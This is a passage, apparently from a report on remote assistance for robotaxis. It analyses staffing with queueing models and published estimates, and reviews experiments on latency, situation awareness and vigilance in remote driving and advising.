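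Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. This time is hard to observe directly because most of the effort is mental, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, calculated the effort from measurements of fan-out and the robots' activity time. An assistant who takes questions from a shared pool has little to remember, but must make sense of every scene from scratch.

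Cummings and Mitchell, who studied people in charge of several uncrewed aircraft, corrected the formula by adding the time a vehicle waits for help to the interaction time in the denominator. A vehicle may wait because the person is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. If the car in the example waits an average of 30 seconds before it gets its 30 seconds of help, fan-out falls from 60 to about 30. The correction lowers fan-out too much when the person is busy with another vehicle, because a waiting car takes up none of their time. It is more reasonable when the person has lost track of the vehicles.

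### From one person to a pool

The wait depends on how many people are on duty and can be calculated with queueing theory. The main quantity is the *offered load*, which is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the handling time in hours. It equals the number of people the requests would keep busy full time.

As an illustration, suppose a fleet has 2,000 active cars, each car sends 2 requests an hour, and each request takes one person 30 seconds to handle. The request rate and handling time are invented. The 4,000 requests an hour require 33.3 hours of work, so the offered load is about 33 people. If 70 people are on duty, each is busy 48 per cent of the time on average. If the offered load exceeds the number of people on duty, the queue grows for as long as the excess lasts, however skilled the staff are.

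Having slightly more people than the load is not enough either, because requests arrive unevenly. The usual tool is a pair of formulas named after Erlang, who derived them for telephone exchanges. For an offered load *a* and *m* people on duty, the first gives the probability *B* that everyone is busy in a system where callers never wait. It starts from B(0) = 1 and adds one person at a time:

B(m) = a × B(m − 1) / (m + a × B(m − 1))

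The second, Erlang C, gives the probability that a request must wait when callers can queue:

P(wait) = B(m) / (1 − (a/m) × (1 − B(m)))

With 34 people on duty in the example, nearly nine in ten requests would wait, and those that did would wait 45 seconds on average. With 54 people, fewer than one in a thousand would wait. With 70, about one in 50 million would, so that many people seems far more than needed.

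One large pool of staff is also more efficient than several small ones. If the same company split its cars and staff into two separate halves, it would need 32 people in each, or 64 in total, to match 54 working as one pool. Waymo's agents can take only the types of request they are certified for, so its 70 people are probably less flexible than 70 who could each take any request.

### Published staffing models

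*Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) gives the most ambitious estimate, which covers all driving in the United States. It assumes that every vehicle drives itself and calls a remote operator when it needs one, with 25.3 million vehicles on the road at the busiest hour of a typical Friday. Goodall had no data on how often vehicles would call, so he used *disengagements* instead. These are the occasions when a company testing in California reports that the software failed or the test driver had to take over.

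Goodall wanted cars to have to wait for help no more often than human drivers are suddenly incapacitated. He estimated the rate of incapacitation at 2.32 per 10 million hours, based on medical emergencies among airline pilots. Waymo reported about one disengagement per 397 hours for 2018, and at that rate roughly one request in 11,000 could wait without exceeding his limit. The table gives the total workforce he calculated, including both 12-hour shifts and the people on their days off.

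| Average time between one vehicle's requests | 1 minute per request | 5 minutes per request | 10 minutes per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,445,392 | 7,193,604 | 14,371,422 |
| 44 hours (Waymo, 2017) | 34,126 | 166,328 | 330,628 |
| 397 hours (Waymo, 2018) | 4,074 | 19,072 | 37,538 |

When Goodall tightened the permitted failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion, the number of remote operators needed grew by only 6.3 per cent. That number depends almost entirely on how often vehicles need help and how long each request takes to handle, and he had to guess both. If vehicles needed five minutes of help every hour, the country would need more remote operators than the 4.4 million people it employs as drivers.

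Waymo's later disclosures allow a rough check of Goodall's calculation. If each car needed help once every 397 hours, Goodall's figure for the time between disengagements, and each request took five minutes, a fleet of 3,000 cars would take up 0.63 of one person's time on average. Meeting his target would require six people on duty. Waymo had about 70, though not all of their work concerns driving. Unless Waymo is vastly overstaffed, disengagements are a poor substitute for requests. Goodall warned that future vehicles might ask for help more often than the disengagement reports suggested.

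Hampshire, Bao and colleagues used the same kind of data in *Beyond safety drivers* (2020). They assumed that a tenth of vehicles are driverless, that each disengages once per 11,000 miles, and that each disengagement takes ten minutes to handle. Under these assumptions, New York would need 103 remote drivers at peak times. Their headline result was that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers, but their New York figures imply fewer. The area's 9.35 billion driverless miles a year, divided among 103 seats, come to about 91 million per seat, which is roughly what 6,700 people drive in a year. The ratio per employee would be lower still, because keeping one seat filled takes several employees. They also called their staffing estimates a lower bound, since a company might assign several people to each case.

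Requests for help can cluster. If a tree falls across a road, the first car to reach it may need help, and so may every car behind it. Hampshire and colleagues modelled this by raising the ratio of the variance in demand to its mean, which is 1 when requests are independent. At a ratio of 4, the number of people needed rose from about 102 to 122 in New York, or by a fifth, and from 12 to 18 in Buffalo, or by half. A company that opens a small, separate centre for each new city would therefore need proportionately more spare staff.

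*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019), a companion paper with almost the same title, studies a system in which one request occupies many people at once. When the car predicts that it may soon need help, software simulates several possible next events, and different people respond to each simulation before the car gets there. The answers could arrive faster than any one person could react. But it is harder to provide ten people for three seconds each than one person for 30 seconds, although the offered load is the same. The paper shows how to calculate staffing for such batches. Its conclusion that remote centres are far more efficient than drivers in the cars again depends on how rarely the cars need help.

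Other researchers have modelled situations where vehicles need help immediately. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) considers remote supervisors who must watch each difficult merge onto a motorway as it happens, which is closer to monitoring than to remote assistance. Because the merges cannot wait in a queue, the paper finds the smallest team that keeps the chance of everyone being busy below a chosen level. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) replaces the assumed arrival rates with measured ones, and counts the potential conflicts in which a merging car and a car already on the road could reach the same point together. The highest number of these conflicts at any one time is the number of supervisors needed to miss none of them.

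The savings are smaller if a person drives the whole trip remotely. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) finds that 0.6 remote drivers per truck would cut labour costs by 40 per cent, and that losses rise steeply below that ratio. With 0.5 drivers per truck, the average wait stays under 20 minutes, a delay that is more tolerable for freight than for passengers. *Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) finds that in ride-hailing, the effect of having fewer remote drivers than cars depends on the size of the fleet relative to its workload. One ratio would therefore not suit every service, even among those where people do all the driving.

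### When many cars ask at once

Most of these models treat requests as independent, or nearly so. Goodall tested his model on a disaster by adding a million vehicles without warning, as if people were fleeing a terrorist attack. In the busiest hour of the night shift, 57 per cent of requests would have to wait, but the average wait would be only 8 seconds. The wait is short mainly because he held each vehicle's request rate constant, so adding a million vehicles to the existing 17.7 million raises the number of requests by less than 6 per cent. In a real emergency, each vehicle would probably also request help more often.

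*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers the opposite extreme, in which 147,000 vehicles need a remote driver at once. It concludes that the 19,072 operators in Goodall's table would be too few. The shortfall would be larger than that comparison suggests, because 19,072 is the entire workforce and only about 5,600 of them would be on the day shift. At five minutes per vehicle, those operators would need more than two hours to reach every vehicle.

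In the illustrative fleet of 2,000 cars, a much smaller shock can overwhelm staff who normally have ample spare capacity. If a shared disruption, such as the San Francisco power cut, raises the rate from 2 requests an hour per car to 10, the cars send 20,000 requests an hour, but 70 people can answer only 8,400. After ten minutes the backlog is about 1,930 requests, and a car that asks at that point waits nearly 14 minutes. If demand then returns to normal, the staff can answer 4,400 more requests an hour than they receive, so they clear the queue in about 26 minutes, roughly 36 minutes after the disruption began.

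This calculation assumes that waiting cars keep sending new questions at the same rate. If each car instead sends no more questions until its first is answered, the backlog peaks at roughly 900 cars, nearly half the fleet, and clears in about ten minutes. Some waiting cars would resolve their own questions and leave the queue, while others would block the road and cause the cars behind them to request help.

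Handling 20,000 requests an hour without more staff would require each person to answer in 12.6 seconds instead of 30. A supervisor would have a strong reason to ask for faster answers. A hurried wrong answer counts as a completed request in queueing formulas, so the supervisor would see the backlog disappear while errors increased.

### What Waymo's totals allow

Waymo's published figures limit how much human help its cars could have received. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. McNamara reported 400,000 paid trips and more than 4 million autonomous miles a week, or about 34 trips and 340 miles for each hour of an assistant's time.

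If every answer takes 30 seconds, a person who never pauses can give 120 an hour. The cars could then have received at most about 3.5 answers per trip, or one every 2.8 miles. But 30 seconds is a guess, and at 10 seconds the maximum rises to about 10.6 answers per trip, or more than one per mile.

Both ceilings are thousands of times higher than the rate of one per 11,000 miles that Hampshire and colleagues used. The true figure could be almost anywhere below them, since people also need breaks and a sensible company keeps staff in reserve. The totals therefore fit a car that rarely needs anyone as well as one that gets help several times on every ride. But there are too few people for someone to be watching each car constantly.

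### Expected errors

Even a small error rate can produce errors every day when staff give many answers. The expected number of wrong answers that a fleet acts on is the number of answers, multiplied by the share that are wrong, multiplied by the share of wrong answers that the vehicles fail to catch. If the illustrative fleet runs all day at its normal rate, its staff give 96,000 answers. If one in 1,000 is wrong and the vehicle-side check catches nine in ten of those 96 errors, cars still act on about ten wrong answers a day.

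Most of those ten errors would probably do no harm, since a car might take a slightly worse path or wait at a clear junction. But a single error rate would count a wrong answer about a school bus the same as one about a dirty seat, so a useful rate has to separate requests by type. The check is also weaker when the car cannot interpret the scene. If it caught only half of the errors, 48 a day would get through.

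An audit could test the first of these rates fairly easily. By the same 3/*n* rule used for Motional's clean record, about 3,000 randomly chosen answers with no mistakes would show that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. The illustrative fleet produces about 3,000 answers in 45 minutes.

### What a fixed ratio secures

Some lawmakers want to fix the number of vehicles per remote worker. A fixed ratio would prevent a company from continually adding cars without adding people, and inspectors could check it easily. But it would not limit how often the cars request help, which affects the workload. *What is worse than a back seat driver?* describes commercial proposals for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles, and argues that what is commercially attractive may not be operationally appropriate. If each car made 2 requests an hour and each request took 30 seconds, 30 cars would take up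 half of one person's time. At 10 requests an hour per car, they would need two and a half people.

A strict ratio could even discourage caution. A company that has to employ a set number of people per vehicle, however often its cars need help, can't reduce its staff by improving its software. During a surge in requests, it could also comply with the law while hundreds of cars waited. MITRE's *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (2025) lists staffing ratios as one of seven elements in the design of an operations centre, alongside incident response and operational resilience.

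Zoox described a more flexible approach. Nalevanko wrote that the company tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are, and that it will call in more of them, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available if needed. Of these measures, only taking cars out of service reduces demand, and it works best before a queue forms, because a car that is already stuck still needs help. A regulator could require something similar by setting a maximum wait for the busiest hour and making the company show, in a simulated citywide failure, that it can meet that limit.

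Outsiders would need several measurements to replace the invented numbers: the time of each request, the wait before a person opened it, the handling time, and the number of people on duty who held the right certificate. Individual request times matter more than averages because they would show how strongly requests cluster. Outsiders would also need the share of answers that are wrong and the share of those wrong answers that the vehicle rejects.

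## Experiments on driving from a distance

Staffing calculations take the quality of the remote person's work for granted. Experiments have measured part of it, mostly for remote driving.

A remote driver sees the road after a delay that varies. Cameras show less than a windscreen does and make depth harder to judge. The seat does not move when the car brakes, street sounds are faint or missing, and a crash would not injure the driver. Researchers know most about delay, partly because a simulator can add it in exact amounts.

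### The 300-millisecond claim

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey warned that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It based this warning on a simulator experiment that Stefan Neumeier and five colleagues published in 2019. Neumeier (2023) reprinted the paper in full in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios*.

Twenty-eight licensed drivers, aged about 27 on average, sat in front of three monitors with a steering wheel and pedals. They followed a winding road, steered a slalom between pylons, and parked. The simulator delayed their commands by 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds and the picture by the same amount. This added 0, 300 or 600 milliseconds in total to the equipment's own delay of about 67 milliseconds.

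With 300 milliseconds of added delay, average speed in the slalom fell by 11 per cent, from 20.1 to 17.9 km/h, and drivers turned the wheel further, but their lane keeping did not get significantly worse. At 600 milliseconds, they drove the slalom 26 per cent slower than with no added delay, and their position on the road varied by about a third more. Delay made no significant difference to parking. The median workload score rose from 4.5 with no added delay to 7.5 at 300 milliseconds and 13 at 600.

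The experiment therefore gives only partial support to the Senate report. The paper's summary states that performance had already deteriorated at about 300 milliseconds, but its discussion describes driving at that delay as "acceptably good". The roads had no other traffic, so the study could not measure how often a driver working with a delay would hit someone. However, Neumeier's team tested only 28 people and used a strict threshold for significance because they made many comparisons, so they could easily have missed a real effect on lane keeping.

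Markey's staff also compared Neumeier's 300 milliseconds, a round-trip delay, with the companies' one-way figures. If the delay is the same each way, Waymo's round-trip delay is 300 milliseconds for its American centres (150 each way) and 500 for the Philippines (250 each way). The Senate report thus overstated what the experiment had shown about danger and made the companies' delays look too short in comparison with the experiment's.

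### Later experiments on delay

*Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) tested delays closer to those of a good mobile connection. Participants drove through a simulated city with pedestrians, traffic lights and vehicles to overtake. Raising the delay from 50 to 150 milliseconds did not significantly affect crashes, completion times, braking, steering or workload.

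*Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) combined three simulator experiments from Sweden in which drivers met hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus. The researchers hid the changes in delay from 88 of the 114 participants. Only three of them suspected that the delay was changing, and two of those raced competitively in simulators. In two of the experiments, drivers felt significantly less in control when the delay was 289 milliseconds, but their measured performance hardly changed.

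A fourth Swedish experiment used a real vehicle on a test track 36 kilometres from the driver's station. Most participants noticed a change at the longest delay, 495 milliseconds, and preliminary results showed significantly higher mental demand and effort.

*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), a Munich study, tested the longest delays of these experiments. Participants took over a simulated car at roadworks, a faulty railway crossing and other places where automation might fail. Crashes were 2.29 times as frequent with 300 milliseconds of added delay as with 100. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 7.55, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third to a more than sevenfold increase.

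Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also argued that heart measurements reveal strain before driving gets worse. Their results table weakens this argument because it shows both heart rate and the time between heartbeats rising with delay, when one should fall as the other rises.

The table below shows the total delay between the driver's command and the visible response. Adding the delays in the two directions seems reasonable because, according to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, Luck and colleagues found in 2006 that the direction of the delay made no difference.

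| Experiment | Participants | Task | Total delay, ms | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neumeier | 28 licensed drivers | Simulated empty road, slalom, parking | 67, 367, 667 | Slower slalom at 367; less steady lane position at 667 |
| Musicant and colleagues | 29 students | Simulated city | 50, 150 | No significant loss |
| Jernberg and Andersson, simulators | 114, including experienced drivers and gamers | Town and country roads with hazards | 74 to 289 | Less sense of control at 289; performance similar |
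| Jernberg and Andersson, real vehicle | 18 | Test track: slalom, reversing, parking | 155, 295, 495 | More mental demand and effort at 495 |
| Trautmannsheimer and colleagues | 25, mostly from a university | Simulated failures of automation | About 413, 500, 700 | More steering corrections; crash result inconclusive |

Drivers seem to cope with a total delay of up to about 300 milliseconds in ordinary driving, and the work becomes noticeably harder at around 500. The limit is lower for precise steering and higher at low speed, which would explain why published limits vary so much. Jernberg and Andersson cite studies that find harm above 170 milliseconds and others in which 500 was acceptable for simple, slow tasks.

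People also appear to adapt to delay better than simple software does, because they can slow down or begin a turn earlier. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) tested a lane-keeping program in 180 simulated runs. The program worked reliably until its picture was between 150 and 225 milliseconds old, when its completion rate collapsed.

The network causes only part of the delay. The Munich simulator took 413 milliseconds to show a response before the researchers added any delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) tested a real car and found that the wheels could lag up to 750 milliseconds behind the driver's command, largely because of the car's steering system. The study concluded that the car was safe to drive remotely only below 20 km/h. A company's latency figure will therefore understate the delay a remote driver experiences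 unless it includes the camera, video compression, screen and steering.

### Delay that changes

A remote driver can learn to compensate for a steady delay by starting each turn a little early. If the delay varies, the driver can't know how early to start. At 30 miles per hour, a delay that varies between 100 and 500 milliseconds would require starting a turn anywhere from 1.3 to 6.7 metres early. A driver who sees no response may also turn the wheel further, and the car then carries out both commands.

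Latency on mobile networks varies. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite tests on 4G in American cities in which latency averaged 82 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 30. Neumeier measured German networks from moving cars and concluded that remote driving was possible in principle, but that the variation made it hard to rely on at all times.

The experimental evidence is less consistent than this explanation suggests. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which people tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. Neumeier's experiment could not confirm this. Drivers kept a less steady position when the delay varied, but they were also driving faster on a different road, so the comparison is weak. Still, 17 of the 28 drivers said their problem was unpredictable delay.

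Results from robotic surgery are mixed too. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), people steered a catheter robot with an average one-way delay of 200 milliseconds. They were slowest when the delay varied a little. They were faster when it varied most than when it was almost steady, but failures rose from two to four as the variation grew. A person guiding a catheter can pause more easily than a driver in traffic can.

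Engineers can make the video delay constant by holding back frames that arrive early, but the driver then sees an older picture on average. This is probably worthwhile when the total delay stays below about 300 milliseconds, and doubtful when it would reach 500.

### Picture, depth, motion and risk

A flat video image makes distances hard to judge. In *Revisiting Direct Control*, Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) tested a remedy with 18 people, mostly students, who remotely drove a car-sized vehicle round a 40-metre obstacle course. The participants used three displays: ordinary camera views, a view from above built from laser distance measurements, and a combination of the two.

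Drivers finished fastest with the combined display and rated it the least demanding, though the time advantage was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The video link added no more than 25 milliseconds of delay, far less than a mobile network would, so the experiment isolates the effect of the view but does not show that the display would work as well on the road.

An earlier study of 150 online participants found that a view from above sometimes made important features harder to notice. Kuczma and colleagues attribute the difference to those participants only watching rather than driving. That makes the earlier result more relevant to remote assistants, who also look at a scene without driving through it.

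Poor video quality is a separate problem. In another of Neumeier's studies, 70 people rated clips of ten street scenes that Waymo recorded and released for research, each compressed to five levels of quality. In two rainy scenes, one at night and one at dawn or dusk, participants considered even the best version too poor to drive by. These ratings were opinions, but Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment in which heavy compression lengthened reaction times.

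In one experiment, drivers with 300 milliseconds of added delay and a video stream of 2,000 kilobits per second kept their average speed within 2 km/h of the average under the best conditions. The researchers could not show this at 500 kilobits per second. A company whose connection has a long delay may therefore recover some performance by sending higher-quality video.

The best evidence on how remote drivers cope without feeling the car move comes from Vay, a company whose staff drive hire cars to customers in Las Vegas from a control room. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes the service as operating without a safety driver in the car. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, surveyed 19 of Vay's remote drivers, and 11 named braking as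 a challenge. Remote drivers can't feel how hard the car is slowing, so they have to infer it from the video.

Hans and Adamy also counted 558 harsh braking events in 2,644 kilometres, or about one every 5 kilometres. Of the events in which drivers braked late for a stop sign or red light, 94 per cent ended in a sudden stop. Delay and poor depth perception could also cause late braking, so these figures do not show how much the lack of motion contributes. To measure that, an experiment would have to test the same drivers in a moving seat with the motion switched on and off.

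Vay compensates by showing braking and acceleration forces on the screen and playing street sounds through the driver's headphones. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes a station that goes further, with a moving platform that reproduces the car's vibration. Neither study tested how much the sound helps.

A few experimental results hint that people may drive more carefully when they cannot be hurt, although some researchers worry about the opposite. After driving in Neumeier's simulator, participants were less confident that they could drive a car remotely, and the median score fell from 2 to 0.5 when they imagined passengers on board. One of the Swedish participants felt "very invisible" to other vehicles and began braking wherever one might appear. But how someone reacts to a simulated child is a poor test of how they would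 behave around real children after months of routine work.

### What drivers can get back

A *predictive display* draws the car where it probably is now, ahead of its position in the delayed video. Musicant and colleagues summarise an experiment by Brudnak in which a 500-millisecond delay cut speed by 30 per cent and increased deviation from the path by 148 per cent. Adding the display raised speed by 29 per cent and reduced deviation by 35 per cent. Drivers then went almost as fast as they did without the delay, but still deviated about 60 per cent more.

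The display that Musicant and colleagues tested brought no measurable benefit at a delay of 150 milliseconds, probably because the delay did little to impair driving. It predicted only the motion of the driver's own car, assuming constant velocity, so it could not show that a pedestrian had stepped off the kerb since the camera captured the scene.

Slower driving is a simpler remedy. Neumeier calculated how much a remote driver must slow down to stop within the same distance as a driver in the car. If *v* is the normal speed, *a* the rate of braking and *t* the total delay, the adjusted speed is:

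adjusted speed = √(v² + a²t²) − at

With braking at 4 metres per second squared, the formula reduces a speed of 45 km/h to about 42 km/h for a delay of 200 milliseconds and to about 38 km/h for a delay of 500 milliseconds. These reductions are surprisingly small, but the formula covers only stopping in a straight line and assumes that reaction time does not change. Neumeier treated curves separately and did not test the method on a real road.

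Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour (about 16 km/h) for remote driving looks sensible by comparison. At that speed a car travels about 2.2 metres in half a second. The limit is also below the 20 km/h that was considered safe for the car in the 5G study, although Tesla has not disclosed the delay its operators work with.

### Who does well, and how much practice they need

Companies have hired ride-hailing drivers, truck drivers and graduates for remote work, but experiments provide little basis for choosing among them. Jernberg and Andersson found little difference in performance between experienced drivers and experienced gamers. Gamers may benefit more from new tools. Musicant and colleagues describe an experiment with a 700-millisecond delay in which a predictive display improved performance by 20 per cent overall, and people who identified as gamers improved nearly twice as much.

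Better evidence on practice comes from Hans and Adamy, who followed 25 trainees on public roads in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. The trainees covered 14,292 kilometres, always with a safety driver in the car. Safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of a trainee's error, or about once every 78 kilometres. Common errors included braking late for signs and reacting late to other road users. Two of the errors would have had a significant chance of damaging the car if the safety driver had not stepped in.

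Interventions fell steeply over a Vay trainee's first 400 kilometres and levelled off between 400 and 500 kilometres. At the trainees' average speeds, that is about 19 to 24 hours of driving. This would be a reasonable minimum for a similar service, but Vay's trainees already had US licences and at least two years of ordinary driving experience. They drove only in daylight and dry weather, on roads with limits of up to 35 miles per hour.

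Some of the improvement may not come from learning. Safety drivers may step in less readily once they trust a trainee, and the average would also improve if weaker trainees left early. Hans works for Vay, which has an interest in showing that its training succeeds. Even so, none of the seven companies that answered Markey has published a comparable record.

### Volunteers, short sessions and rare crashes

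Most participants in these experiments were young, and many were students. Researchers often defend this choice by arguing that future remote drivers will be young and comfortable with technology. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of 23 people guiding a car past simulated roadworks, more cautiously treats its young sample as a best case.

Neumeier's sessions lasted up to an hour, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. In the Swedish experiments, drivers whose longest delays came last tended to blame their own tiredness. Delay may well do more harm late in a shift than could be seen in these sessions.

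Crashes are too rare to compare in small experiments, so researchers measure speed and steering instead. Some designs exclude the worst failures. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) tested nine people and counted a run as valid only if the vehicle did not roll over or leave the road for five seconds. Even Vay's 14,292 kilometres, less than many Americans drive in a year, are far too few to estimate how often a remote driver would seriously injure someone.

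### When the person only advises

The companies object that delay matters little to a remote assistant, because the vehicle keeps driving itself. They are right about avoiding collisions. If a cyclist swerves, the car has to brake before a remote assistant could respond, so it makes no difference whether the assistant sees the swerve 150 or 250 milliseconds late.

The objection is weaker when the answer depends on something the car cannot judge for itself. Suppose a remote assistant correctly reports that a school bus has no active signals. If the bus driver switches them on before the car moves, the car will act on an answer that is now wrong.

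The important quantity is the time between the assistant's last look at the relevant detail and the car's action. If an assistant takes three seconds to decide and enter an answer, Waymo's median latency brings the total to 3.5 seconds from the Philippines and 3.3 seconds from an American centre. A pedestrian walks nearly 5 metres in either case, so moving the work to the United States would do little to keep advice current. Markey's office asked whether high latency had given the assistant in the Austin school bus case an outdated view, but the time a person takes to answer adds much more delay than latency does.

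Companies could reduce this risk by making answers expire after a few seconds, or by having the assistant watch until the car completes the manoeuvre. With the second measure, each request would take longer to handle, and companies would need more staff. The number of extra staff would depend on how often cars ask for help. Musicant and colleagues report that Cruise, a former robotaxi company, confirmed a rate of about once every four to five miles.

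The experiments on remote driving cannot establish how often a remote assistant's advice goes out of date. *Introducing ROADS* compared ways to guide an automated car, which is closer to the assistant's job, but it left out latency. A direct test would show assistants street scenes that change at unpredictable moments, vary the latency, and count the answers that are wrong by the time the car moves.

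## Experiments on waiting, attention and approving a machine's proposal

A remote assistant can answer wrongly even when the picture on the screen is up to date. The assistant has not seen what led up to the scene, has only seconds to understand it, and usually answers a question that the vehicle's software has framed. Psychologists have studied these difficulties since the 1940s, but mostly in other occupations. The experiments on remote assistants are recent and small.

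### Making sense of an unfamiliar street

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. A driver builds it during the journey, while a remote assistant begins to assess the scene only after a request arrives, as the experts in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) emphasised. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues argued in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (2021) that remote operation differs enough from ordinary driving to need its own rules on training and equipment.

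The best-known model of situation awareness, which Mica Endsley developed with military pilots, has three levels: perceiving objects, understanding them and predicting what they will do. For *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues asked ten people to watch eight driving clips and describe what was happening and what might happen next. Their descriptions mixed understanding with prediction instead of moving from one to the other. A remote assistant asked only to identify an object has probably also noticed where a nearby cyclist is heading, but can't tell the vehicle this with a yes-or-no answer.

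People also miss a lot when watching video of a road. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, analysed answers from 94 drivers who watched 16 clips filmed from a moving car. After each clip they typed answers to three questions, such as what colour the traffic lights were or what might soon make them brake. They got about half right. Scores fell by more than a quarter when she counted only confident correct answers, so participants had been unsure of many answers they got right. The test was harder than a real request in one respect, because people had to answer from memory after the clip ended.

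Half of the clips included a small inset showing the road behind, which Mutzenich expected to help. Scores on those clips were slightly but consistently lower. None of the questions concerned anything in the inset, so the experiment measured how much it distracted participants and could not detect a benefit. Still, the result is a useful warning against adding camera views on the assumption that more information always helps. Street sounds made no difference.

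Her next experiment more closely resembled a remote assistant's job. Participants saw a stationary car's surroundings in 360-degree video and chose whether it should continue, turn left, turn right or reverse. The obstacles included cones, closed gates and parked vehicles. On an ordinary monitor, the 47 people with usable data took 5.8 seconds on average to decide and were right about 92 per cent of the time. With a headset that let them look around by turning their heads, they took 4.7 seconds and were right about 96 per cent of the time. They took about a quarter longer to decide at closed gates than at roadworks where a worker signalled the way.

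An error rate of 4 to 8 per cent is high for such simple choices, and real requests are probably harder. Mutzenich and her colleagues discarded 22 of the 90 clips they filmed because the correct decision was debatable, and a car that requests help may well be in such a situation. But her participants were ordinary drivers with eight practice clips, and a trained assistant should do better.

Headsets can cause nausea, and Mutzenich recommends them only for short periods. They may help partly because operators can look around faster. Companies could also achieve this by showing all the important views at once. Mutzenich cites early field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles in which operators first panned the camera around the scene, and the panning alone took 18 seconds.

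### Choosing when to go

Judging moving traffic is harder than choosing a direction. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) had 37 drivers act as remote assistants to a simulated shuttle bus. The bus had stopped at a busy junction because it could not receive the traffic signal's data. Participants watched the oncoming traffic and pressed a button when they thought the bus could safely turn left. Each did this 24 times, with and without fog, and with and without coloured boxes that the software drew around relevant road users.

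Participants took an average of 23 seconds without the boxes and 28 seconds with them. Much of this was waiting, since 5 to 12 vehicles per lane had to pass before the first gap. In fog, which cut visibility to 25 metres, there were about 0.41 collisions per turn without the boxes and about 0.11 with them, the same as the average in clear weather. The boxes also reduced the mental demand participants reported in fog from 17.6 to 12.5 on a 21-point scale.

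These collision rates are alarming, but the bus in the experiment carried out every instruction. A real vehicle with a working vehicle-side check should not turn into a car it can detect, even when told to. Participants also knew that nobody could get hurt. The software can only draw boxes around what the sensors have detected, so if the vehicle misses a pedestrian, that person will have no box and the assistant may overlook them. The experiment did not test missing or wrong boxes.

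Schrank and colleagues concluded that quick decisions are less safe, and advised against time limits for remote assistants. The advice is sensible, but their results support it only indirectly. The boxes made people slower and safer, perhaps because people could see more of the traffic they had to wait for. Fog increased collisions without significantly changing decision times. To show that haste causes errors, an experiment would have to vary the time allowed and keep the display the same.

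Seeing the scene earlier also helps. Reisinger (2025), in *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, gave 47 people different amounts of time to watch a simulated street before they took over driving. Extra time helped most when the traffic was complex. Remote assistants also need to work out who is moving and where, although they do not take over the driving.

### Watching for something rare

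Someone who monitors vehicles continuously has more context than an assistant who waits for requests, but must stay alert while almost nothing happens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study this problem in 1943, when the air force wanted to know why airborne radar operators missed German submarines. In the test he published in 1948, people watched a pointer that moved round a dial in steps, about one a second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened roughly 12 times in half an hour.

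Detection fell by about 10 to 15 per cent after the first half-hour, then declined more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. This decline is called the *vigilance decrement*. Even highly motivated people made mistakes, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* reports that later experiments found substantial declines on many tasks within sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. It also notes that most of these tasks were dull and undemanding, so the results may not apply to an ordinary office.

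*The vigilance decrement* reviews 75 years of work and shows that researchers still disagree about why attention lapses. If the task is boring, giving people more to do should help, but if sustained attention is exhausting, more work would make things worse and they need rest.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about how automation affects the people who back it up. She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest. People then lose skill because they rarely practise, but they need more skill than before because they take over only when something is wrong. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

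Her argument applies only partly to today's remote assistants. They get the cases that the software finds hard, and such cases should make up a growing share of their work as the software improves. But an assistant who serves a whole fleet may answer hundreds of requests a week, so for now assistants lack practice only with rare types of request. Someone who confirms clear roads all day may not have seen a flooded underpass since training. Waymo recertifies its assistants every six months, but this would help only if the tests include such cases.

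Requests for help solve a good part of the vigilance problem, because remote assistants who are notified don't have to spot a rare event among hours of normal driving. But notifications don't help with Koopman's confused car, which never sends a request. Quiet periods may also leave assistants drowsy when a request does arrive.

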